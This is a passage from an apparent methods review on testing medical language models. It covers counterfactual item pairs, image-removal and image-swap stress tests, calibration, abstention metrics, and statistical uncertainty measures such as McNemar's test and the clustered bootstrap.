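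To find out whether the oversights came from missing knowledge, the researchers took 137 cases in which two smaller Gemini models had chosen a drug on the patient's allergy list. They repeated the list at the end of the prompt, and in 117 cases (85.4%) the models no longer chose a listed drug. The errors therefore usually came from failing to apply the allergy list when it appeared earlier in a long prompt, not from missing knowledge. The test does not show whether the new answers were otherwise right. A model could also pass by avoiding antibiotics in general, which a control group of patients whose allergies don't affect the choice would detect.

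### Following cancer patients over time

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) follows treatment over a much longer period. Its benchmark uses records from two Chinese hospitals of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. It divides care into six phases, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment, and has 941 cases, each covering one patient in one phase. Each case gives the model only what doctors knew at that point, and the model answers in free text.

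Cancer specialists wrote templates for what a good answer should contain in each phase, and the team adapted these to each patient, producing 17,688 criteria. A language model marks the answers against these criteria. For decisions, an answer earns 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets, 0 for an omission and -0.5 for an error. The score is the average multiplied by 100, with a minimum of zero. The automated marks matched those of three physicians 80% of the time, close to the 84% agreement among the physicians.

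The table gives the best decision score among 30 models and the share of decision criteria that all the models together omitted or got wrong.

| Phase | Best score | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests | 96.7 (GPT-5.1) | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 94.7 (GPT-5.1) | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 56.0 (Gemini 3.1) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 94.3 (GPT-5.1) | 19.3% | 3.2% |
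| Side effects | 83.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 82.0 (GPT-5.1) | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong diagnostic scores don't ensure reliable care later on. But scores fall most at staging, which comes before any treatment. Part of that fall comes from the penalty for errors. If errors scored 0, the pooled scores would be at most about 73 for diagnosis and 49 for staging, which is still a large gap.

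The last two phases, side effects and follow-up, provide more evidence of how models handle treatment history. The best models did worse there than in choosing the initial treatment, and the most common failure in follow-up was leaving something out. Unsupported claims were also more common. In the median model, 7.5% of answers about diagnosis violated at least one criterion against claims the record doesn't support, compared with 46.1% for side effects and 50.6% for follow-up. One response recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the patient was still receiving it.

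The prompt's wording affected what the models omitted. When the prompt asked only for the patient's status and the next step, decision scores fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised scores for 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but also made 28 models less faithful to the record. Some omissions in the main results may therefore have occurred because it was unclear what the answer should cover, not because the models failed to use the history. Like RxEval, the benchmark never changes a patient's earlier treatment to see whether the advice changes. It also tests each phase separately, whereas the OncoRounds cases followed a patient through successive rounds.

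### Errors about time

Whether a treatment has failed depends on how long the patient has had it, and models can misread details about duration. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) turned three medical guidelines into decision trees and had GPT-4o work through them by answering yes-or-no questions about invented patients. On 99 vignettes about lower back pain, its F1 score for choosing the right branch was 0.72. It mainly struggled to distinguish a first episode that began within the past 12 weeks from pain that began in the same period but had not improved after one to six weeks. The model that built the trees also extracted time limits less precisely than other criteria, and the researchers had to correct for this.

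Deng and colleagues don't report how many errors involved time, and the two branches can overlap. One sample vignette describes a man ten weeks into his first episode of back pain but doesn't include whether it has improved, so he could fit either branch. A history-based item should state when the treatment started, how long it lasted and what has changed since. The writer can then vary only the duration. For example, a fever that persists one day after the 68-year-old's first dose of amoxicillin is no reason to change the drug, but a fever that persists after a full course is.

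### Ignoring history and overreacting to it

A model that ignores earlier treatment will recommend amoxicillin both for the untreated man and for the man who took all 15 doses. It gets the first item right and the second wrong, so pairwise scoring detects the fault. The opposite fault is harder to detect, because a model that avoids amoxicillin whenever a case mentions an earlier course will get both items right.

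Catching this requires a control case in which the earlier treatment doesn't matter. For example, the man might have taken amoxicillin for a dental infection two years ago, recovered fully and had no side effects. Amoxicillin would then still be the best drug for his pneumonia.

| | Untreated | Amoxicillin just failed | Amoxicillin worked two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the history | Amoxicillin | Reassess | Amoxicillin |
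| Ignores the history | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin |
| Overreacts to it | Amoxicillin | Reassess | Reassess |

Over many such cases, the tester can compare how often the model abandons the original drug after a real failure and after the irrelevant course. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the model responds to failure but also overreacts in some of the controls. If both are 80%, it is reacting only to the mention of the drug. The version with missed doses is a subtler test, because the model has to recognize that the patient didn't take the drug consistently enough to show whether it works.

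Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar test in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. The two items in each pair differ in a fact such as the patient's age, kidney function or pregnancy, so that a warning about a drug applies to only one of them. The table shows how often some of the 28 models were right when the warning applied, when it didn't, and on both items in a pair.

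| | Warning applies | Warning doesn't apply | Both items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.7% | 7.4% | 3.4% |

Most models were much better at raising a warning than at withdrawing it, which looks like overreaction. Hou and colleagues note that the models' explanations often mentioned the changed fact even though the final answer kept the old warning. The answer format may explain some of this, because when no warning applies the right answer is sometimes "None of the above", which models tend to avoid for other reasons. A tester can rule out this explanation by making the right answer in every version a named action, as in the pneumonia items.

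Drafting such pairs with language models takes little work, but many of the drafts will be faulty. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to alter 150 cases just enough to change the right decision, and only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In more than half of the failures, the altered case still called for the original decision. A model that correctly gave the same answer to both versions would be marked as ignoring the history. Clinicians should therefore check every pair before anyone uses it.

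## Checking that correct answers rest on the evidence in the case

Paired items can expose a model that ignores a patient's treatment history, but a model can also ignore the rest of the case and still give the right answer. If it answers "pneumonia" for the 68-year-old, the answer may be based on the shadow on the X-ray, but it may also come from a copy of the case in the training data, a clue in the answer options, or how common the disease is at his age. All of these lead to the same answer, so the tester has to change the item and see whether the answer changes as it should.

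A model may answer correctly from memory, because many test cases are public. The scoping review *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* raises the possibility that models have already seen the exam questions, since most of the questions may be available online. Journal cases have the same problem, because the journal publishes the diagnosis along with the case.

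Clues in the options usually come from how people write them. Suppose the options are amoxicillin by mouth, amoxicillin by injection, doxycycline by mouth and furosemide by mouth. Someone who knows no medicine could guess amoxicillin by mouth, because it shares the most with the other options and writers often make wrong options by altering the right one.

### Five changes to an item

The easiest check is to hide the case, show only the options and require an answer. If a model is allowed to decline, it often will, as Afrasyab's models did on MedQA, and the tester won't learn what it could have guessed. The tester should compare the score with the best guess from base rates (how common each disease is), since using them is legitimate. In the invented case, a model that always says "heart failure" is right 60% of the time, so the comparison score is 60%, not 50%. Only a higher score suggests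 that the model is relying on memory or on clues in the options.

The tester can then restore the case and either remove the decisive finding or replace it with its opposite. The correct answer can differ between these two versions. The table applies the earlier probabilities to a version of the vignette that mentions both the film and the crackles.

| X-ray | Crackles | Probability of pneumonia | Better answer |
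|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Present | 80% | Pneumonia |
| Not mentioned | Present | 67% | Pneumonia |
| Clear | Present | 27% | Heart failure |
| Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 40% | Heart failure |

If the tester deletes only the film, the crackles still make pneumonia the better answer, so a model is right to keep that diagnosis. If the tester instead changes the film to a clear one, a model that still answers "pneumonia" is wrong. Reversing a finding is therefore a stronger check than deleting it when other findings support the same diagnosis. It also helps to ask for a probability, because a good model's estimate should fall from 80% to 67% when the film is deleted, even though its diagnosis stays the same.

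Reversing a finding takes more care than deleting it. The writer has to remove every other trace of the old finding, such as a later note that mentions the shadow, or the new case will contradict itself. Deleting a negative finding such as "no chest pain" doesn't reverse it, because the vignette then leaves open whether the patient has chest pain.

Next, the tester shuffles the answer options. The correct disease stays the same, so a model that picks a different disease is reacting to the position or letter of the options. Several shuffles are better than one because some answers change by chance.

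The last check is to use unpublished or fictional cases, which can't have been in the model's training data. A common substitute is to compare accuracy on cases published before and after the model's training cutoff. Lower accuracy on the newer cases suggests memorization of the older ones, unless the newer cases are harder.

### Removing and swapping medical images

Topol and co-authors (2026) ran most of these checks on questions with medical images, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, among other models. The figures below come from the September 2025 preprint, which describes six stress tests. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed or swapped the images.

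| Accuracy (%) | *JAMA* cases, image removed | NEJM cases, image removed | NEJM cases that need the image, image removed | NEJM cases, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 → 83 | 81 → 68 | 66 → 38 | 83 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 → 75 | 80 → 65 | 67 → 37 | 81 → 48 |
| o3 | 85 → 83 | 81 → 67 | 62 → 38 | 77 → 53 |
| o4-mini | 80 → 78 | 76 → 66 | 59 → 34 | 72 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 70 → 69 | 67 → 37 | 46 → 3 | 37 → 42 |

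The first test removed the images from 1,141 *JAMA* cases and 743 *NEJM* cases. GPT-5's score fell by less than 4 points on the *JAMA* cases. This doesn't show that the model ignores images, because clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that the text alone was enough for most *JAMA* cases.

The second test used only NEJM questions that the team had selected as unanswerable without the image. Four of the five models still scored 34% to 38%, whereas random guessing among five options would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the best response to a missing image.

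One of these questions consists only of "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini all correctly chose dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. They chose it again after the team shuffled the options, so they weren't relying on its letter. They may have memorized the published question, or they may have chosen dermatomyositis because journals often publish photographs of it.

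Across all the questions in this group, shuffling (the third test) lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 38% to 32%. These percentages imply a set of 175 questions, so GPT-5 answered ten fewer correctly. With the images, it answered eight more correctly after the same shuffle. Changes this small in both directions could easily be chance, though the preprint attributes such drops to reliance on the format.

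The fourth test is more informative. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily as the team replaced more of the wrong options with other diseases. With all four replaced and the right answer still listed, accuracy was exactly 20%, the rate expected from guessing. If GPT-5 had only favoured diseases that often appear in such quizzes, it would probably have kept some of its advantage. It more likely recognised the original set of options or inferred the answer from how they related to one another.

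With the images, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66% to 91%. The preprint suggests that models rely more on the image when the text gives weaker clues. A simpler explanation is that the new wrong options matched the image less closely and were easier to rule out.

### What the swapped images show

In the fifth test, the team replaced each image with one showing a disease from the wrong options, so that disease became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The team interpreted the drop as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the image.

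The drop is large, but GPT-5 still gave the new correct answer 52% of the time, which is evidence that it uses images. A model that had only memorised the original answers would keep giving them and score close to zero.

The other half could have several causes, as two published examples show. When the team replaced the dermatomyositis picture with one of porphyria, which can also affect the skin, four of the five models still answered "dermatomyositis". They may have remembered the original question, or the two pictures may have looked alike. In the other example, the team replaced a scan showing a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal, with a picture of a brain aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disease. Memory of the original answer can't explain this, because Paget disease was neither the old answer nor the new one. The models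 may have misread the picture, or it may have been a poor example of an aneurysm.

The replacement pictures came from a web search, and the team checked that each one matched its label. Doctors' scores on the swapped questions would show how hard the new pictures were. Counting how often a model wrongly gave the original answer would help distinguish possible memorization from other causes of error.

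The preprint also combines the first five tests into one robustness score, which is hard to interpret. A model loses points in the first test if its accuracy drops without the images, and in the second if its accuracy stays above chance. A model that made no use of the images would therefore get full marks on the first test.

### Testing combinations of findings

Removing one finding at a time can miss a fault that appears only when several findings occur together. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) therefore chose eight findings from each of 500 DDXPlus cases and tested five small open models on every subset, or 256 versions per case. They did the same with six findings from each of 400 case reports.

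For each version they calculated a margin, which is the log probability the model gives to a diagnosis minus the log probability of its closest rival. They then measured how much two or more findings change the margin together, beyond their separate effects. For two findings, the formula is

interaction = margin with both − margin with the first only − margin with the second only + margin with neither

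For the perfect reader in the invented case, the margin for pneumonia is the natural logarithm of its odds. The odds are 4 with both the shadow and the crackles, 3.33 with only the shadow, 2 with only the crackles and 0.67 with neither. The interaction is

1.39 − 1.20 − 0.69 − 0.41 = −0.91

The interaction is negative because the two findings partly repeat each other. A model that treated them as independent would double-count the shared evidence and have an interaction of zero. A large interaction can therefore be correct, and someone has to judge whether it makes medical sense.

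On DDXPlus, interactions that reflected plausible support for a diagnosis or ordinary conflict between diagnoses made up 87% to 90% of the total interaction strength in every model. Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest interactions without knowing which model they came from or how the software had classified them. They accepted 111, questioned eight and rejected 11.

All 11 rejected interactions came from a group of 20 that the software had flagged because a negative finding seemed to support a diagnosis. In one, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently made Guillain-Barré syndrome more likely. The reviewers accepted the other nine, so a flagged interaction needed a closer look but was not necessarily wrong. The 11 rejections out of 130 are not an error rate, because Liao and colleagues picked the sample to include many suspicious cases.

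Tests of single findings would have caught none of the 11 faults, and tests of pairs would have caught four. This comparison favours larger groups, because the 11 faults came from a search that went up to three findings. Such a search needs 93 versions of each case, instead of the nine needed to test single findings.

A strange interaction may not affect the diagnosis, so Liao and colleagues also removed suspicious findings from whole cases. In one test they deleted a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the margin for that disease fell by 9.5, so its odds relative to the closest competing diagnosis fell by a factor of about 13,000, but it remained the top diagnosis. In BioMistral-7B, the margin fell by 6.1 and another diagnosis became the top one. A relative's illness is evidence, but these models gave it enormous weight, perhaps because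 the sentence named the disease.

Other faults mattered less. Removing the statement about travel strongly changed the models' preferences in 11.6% of the cases where it had looked influential, compared with 5.6% of control cases. Removing skin findings did so in 29% to 32% of suspicious cases and 45% of cases where the findings were medically relevant, so the models reacted most where they should have. Liao and colleagues conclude that accuracy can hide faults in how models use evidence. The examples support this for small models, with up to eight billion parameters, but don't show how common the faults are in leading ones. The method also needs the probability of each option, which rules out most closed models.

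### An imaginary organ

Testing models on fictional medicine rules out memory as an explanation for correct answers. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot and colleagues invented an organ called the Glianorex. They used language models to write textbooks about it, then multiple-choice questions based on the textbooks, in English and French. The models they tested had never seen the textbooks but averaged 64% on the questions. Physicians scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

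Nobody can know anything about the Glianorex without reading the textbooks, so the models must have used clues in the questions and options. The physicians apparently couldn't use those clues. One possible reason is that language models wrote the questions, and a model may be able to pick out the option another model would write as the correct one. If so, the result is a warning mainly about model-written questions, and questions written by people may contain fewer such clues.

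The result shows that a score of 64% on a new set of questions may be little evidence of medical knowledge, so a test writer should measure what models score without the necessary information before interpreting what they score with it. Models may still use medical knowledge to answer real medical questions, because a model can use that knowledge where it has some and rely on clues only where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

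A tester could use the same invented organ to check whether a model uses the evidence it receives. The tester would supply a textbook page with the question, then change one fact on the page so that a different option becomes correct. The model's answer should change if it relies on the page rather than on the wording of the options.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the model's explanation is simpler but unreliable, because a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. In the sixth stress test, reviewers found correct answers with wrong explanations, including some that described features the image didn't have. When a model misread an image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini.

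Models can also describe images they were never given. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, quotes a Stanford study in which leading models wrote detailed descriptions and reasoning about such images, including signs of disease. One model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays.

Sometimes the explanation contains the right observation and the answer ignores it. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives an example that asks whether a patient's liver is normal but shows a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. A model trained on text alone noted that the image was the wrong type, but still reported a normal liver. A version trained on images and text declined to answer. Some of the drug warnings in Hou and colleagues' study had the same fault. A high score for written reasoning, like the 91% in OncoRounds,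 therefore doesn't prove that the answers depended on the reasoning.

An explanation is still useful as a prediction the tester can check. If the model attributes its pneumonia diagnosis to the shadow on the chest film, replacing the film with a clear one should make the model much less confident. If its confidence doesn't change and no other finding explains why, the explanation was wrong. If its confidence falls, the film did affect the answer, though perhaps not in the way the model described.

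Explanations also let a doctor check individual claims against the record. If the model writes that the film shows a shadow, but the film is clear, the doctor has found a false statement, whether or not it influenced the diagnosis.

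## Scoring the answers and estimating their uncertainty

Once the items are sound, the tester has to score the model's answers and estimate how much of each score is due to chance. Accuracy is enough for ordinary exam items, but most other items need a different measure.

| Kind of item | Score |
|---|---|
| One right answer | Accuracy |
| The same case with and without noise | Number of answers that changed, in each direction |
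| Two versions with different right answers | Pairwise accuracy |
| Experts disagree about the answer | Credit based on the experts' votes |
| The model states a probability | Brier score and calibration error |
| The model may decline or ask | Coverage and wrong-decision rate |
| Free text | A rubric, marked by clinicians or by a validated language model |

None of these scores reflects how much harm a wrong answer would do, which requires separate weights.

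### Comparing two versions of the same items

Suppose a model answers 200 items, then answers them again with a distracting statement in each one.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right without noise | 136 | 24 |
| Wrong without noise | 10 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 73%, a drop of 7 points. To find out whether chance could explain the drop, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 34 items where one answer was right and the other wrong. If the noise made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would then occur only 2.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation:

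(|24 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 4.97

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The standard error of the drop is √(34 − 14²/200) ÷ 200, or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the true drop is probably between 1 and 13 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate groups of 200 items, the interval would run from −1 to 15 points, and the drop would look as if it could be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same pairing for comparing two models, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

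McNemar's test only detects an imbalance between right answers lost and gained, so it would miss the changes in a model that lost 24 and gained 23. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) therefore counts changes in both directions, which it calls correctness flips. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a flip, so the tester should also record changes of answer.

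Yang and Wu found many such changes when they let Qwen ask for information as well as diagnose or abstain. Of its 32 wrong diagnoses, 14 became correct diagnoses or deferrals. The total fell only to 30, so there must have been at least 12 new errors.

Some answers change between runs even when the case does not. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these analyses, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If 20 of the 200 items change between two runs of the clean version, the added noise explains only about 14 of the 34 changes between the clean and noisy versions.

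Comparing many models also produces false positives. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, and about 12 of them would pass a 5% test by chance even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that a ranking needs both pairing by question and a correction for the number of comparisons. Yang and Wu use the Holm correction, which for three comparisons requires the strongest result to pass at 1.7%, the next at 2.5% and the last at 5%.

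### Scoring stated confidence

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. The tester groups the answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score works on single answers:

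Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures, and a model that always gives a probability of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

In this invented example, three models each answer ten four-option items and get seven right.

| | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
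| Model A | 90% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model C | 90% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Model C's confidence does, because all three of its errors are among its low-confidence answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score doesn't reward this, because a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability for each answer.

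ECE also doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on diseases that blister the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.25 and Gemini Pro 3 had 0.08, but their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude's figures are close to those of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so Claude may have been underconfident.

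The choice of answer key also affects measured calibration. When the probability of pneumonia is 77%, a perfect reader says 77%. If the key is the most likely diagnosis, this reader is right every time and appears underconfident by 23 percentage points. The tester therefore has to measure calibration against confirmed diagnoses. Even then, the perfect reader's average Brier score on such cases is 0.18, because the diagnosis is uncertain. When the true probability is known, the tester can instead use the squared distance between it and the stated probability, which is zero for the perfect reader. Sun and colleagues used this measure when they trained models to state accurate probabilities.

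### Do models know when they are wrong?

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties. The models had to divide 100% of confidence among each question's four options. According to the abstract, average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. For model C above, the difference would be 36 points.

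The paper's own table gives a slightly wider range. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points more confident when right, while four models were more confident when wrong, Qwen2-7B by 1.9 points. The difference shows whether confidence can be used to find errors, and for these older models confidence mostly couldn't be used that way. The difference doesn't measure calibration, since model B is perfectly calibrated and has a difference of zero.

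Newer models look better on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, 100 in each of 20 specialties, then asked the models how certain each answer was.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
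| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

The lowest ECE values may be mostly due to chance, because Boie and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each set of 100 questions and then averaged the results. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time and its 100 answers fall evenly into five confidence groups. Accuracy in each group of 20 will still differ from 90% by chance, giving an ECE of about 0.05. The models with scores near 0.06 may be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, but the result for preventive medicine is too large for chance to explain.

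Results on medical images are worse. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether models could detect a type of heart attack from an ECG. ChatGPT's average confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, while Gemini's was 93.9% and 92.7%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50% confidence.

Asking a model the same question many times may give a better estimate of its uncertainty than asking how sure it is. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* used 20 runs per case. For Gemini 3 Pro, a measure of answer consistency had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the confidence the model stated on the first run. The 95% intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

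Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Scoring a model that can decline

When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy can be calculated over all cases or only over the cases it answered. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of how models revise diagnoses, reports both. Accuracy on answered cases rises if the model declines the hard ones, so it needs to be reported with coverage, the share of all cases the model answers, and the wrong-decision rate, the share of all cases it answers wrongly.

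Two invented systems with the same accuracy among answered cases show why. Each sees 100 cases.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among answered | Coverage | Wrong-decision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 81 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| System Y | 18 | 2 | 80 | 90% | 20% | 2% |

System Y makes fewer errors but leaves 80 cases to the doctors. Which system is more useful depends partly on how well the doctors do. If they get exactly 90% of the declined cases right, both systems lead to 90 right answers in total. If the doctors do better than that, system Y leads to more right answers, and if they do worse, system X does. (In practice the declined cases will probably be harder than average, so the doctors' usual accuracy may be too optimistic.)

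A tester can also set the coverage by accepting only answers above a chosen confidence level. With a cut-off of 80%, model C from the calibration example answers five of its ten items and gets all five right. No cut-off helps model B, because all its answers have the same confidence.

Accuracy among answered cases is hard to compare between systems because each may have answered different cases, so Yang and Wu ran no paired test on it. They instead compared the numbers of right and wrong decisions over all 200 situations. Letting Qwen ask for information significantly reduced its number of right decisions, but the small change in wrong decisions was well within what chance could produce.

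These measures don't show whether the model declined the right cases. If clinicians have marked which cases have no definite answer, the tester can use two rates from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on health records. The over-commitment rate is the share of undecidable cases in which the model gives a definite answer, and the over-abstention rate is the share of decidable cases in which it declines. In Machcha and colleagues' small labelled sample, these rates were 87% and 18%. A model that answered everything would get 100% and 0%. CliniCARE-Bench also requires the model to indicate whether data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous, because ordering a test can fix only the first problem.

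### How many cases are enough?

If a model gets 20 of 25 cases right, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 61% to 91%. With 160 right out of 200, the interval is 74% to 85%. Both intervals come from the Wilson formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this formula and Bayesian methods for small tests. The usual formula, accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when a model gets every case right. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

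Pairing the models' answers by case helps, but 20 to 30 cases are still too few to rank models of similar ability. If two models answer the same 25 cases, and one is right on five that the other gets wrong while the reverse never happens, the gap is 20 points, but McNemar's test gives a 6% probability of a split this uneven by chance. Significance at the 5% level would take six such cases and none in the other direction, a gap of 24 points. A tester needs about 870 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points when exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the cases.

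OncoRounds has 20 cases, and Rao and colleagues used 29. The simple formula doesn't apply exactly to their scores, which combine several answers per case. Large gaps between models are probably real, but the order of models with similar scores could easily change with a different set of cases.

Running each case several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from random variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two runs per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A tester who runs 25 cases ten times therefore still has a sample of 25 cases.

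Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is not a good substitute for sampling several answers to each question. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one that it always gets right. The answers no longer vary between runs, but in Miller's true-or-false example the variance between questions triples. The change also makes the model under test behave differently from the one doctors will use.

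Several items about one patient don't count as independent either. Suppose the 200 items in the noise experiment came from 40 patients with five items each. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per patient − 1) × correlation between items from the same patient

If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 items provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval for the 7-point drop, originally 1 to 13 points, widens by a factor of √3 to about −3 to 17 points and now includes zero.

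*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. A test with ten noisy versions of each vignette has the same structure as the ten-template set, although patient cases may be less alike than variants of one mathematics problem.

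The tester can allow for this by resampling patients, a method called the clustered bootstrap. In the example, a computer draws 40 patients at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all five items for each patient drawn. It calculates the drop in accuracy, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Yang and Wu used this method with their 50 patients, each shown at four stages.

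The bootstrap and McNemar's test disagreed on one of Yang and Wu's results. Qwen was 10.5 percentage points more likely to give a diagnosis after its own question than after a random one. The bootstrap interval, from 1 to 20 points, excluded zero, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.052. They call the result inconclusive, which is sensible when the conclusion depends on the choice of method. Resampling also can't make up for having too few patients. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

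### Finding no severe errors

If a test of 100 cases finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance that 100 independent cases contain no severe error is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n when n cases contain no severe errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies the rule to trials with more than 30 patients. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without a severe error.

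The rule assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they catch only half, the limit for 100 cases doubles to about 6%. The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on, so finding no severe errors in 100 pneumonia vignettes gives no upper limit for the error rate in pregnancy cases.

### Grading free text with a language model

Free-text answers need a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain or avoid. For the 68-year-old whose full course of amoxicillin failed, the rubric could give a point for each step in the answer key and subtract one for repeating amoxicillin without a reason. Clinicians can mark a few hundred answers this way, but larger tests usually use another language model to grade them.

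The best model graders can agree with doctors almost as well as doctors agree with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine model graders with ten physicians, who marked answers to 3,800 questions adapted from medical students' flashcards. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.694 with the physicians' majority, while a single physician averaged 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. Each question asked for one missing piece of text, and the graders could see the reference answer, so this result may not hold for grading full treatment plans.

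Graders may also favour their own answers. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 points more favourably than graders from other model families did. Some of that gap could reflect leniency towards all answers. To separate the two, a tester would subtract how much more favourably the model rates other models' answers than the other graders do. Either way, a model under test shouldn't also be the grader.

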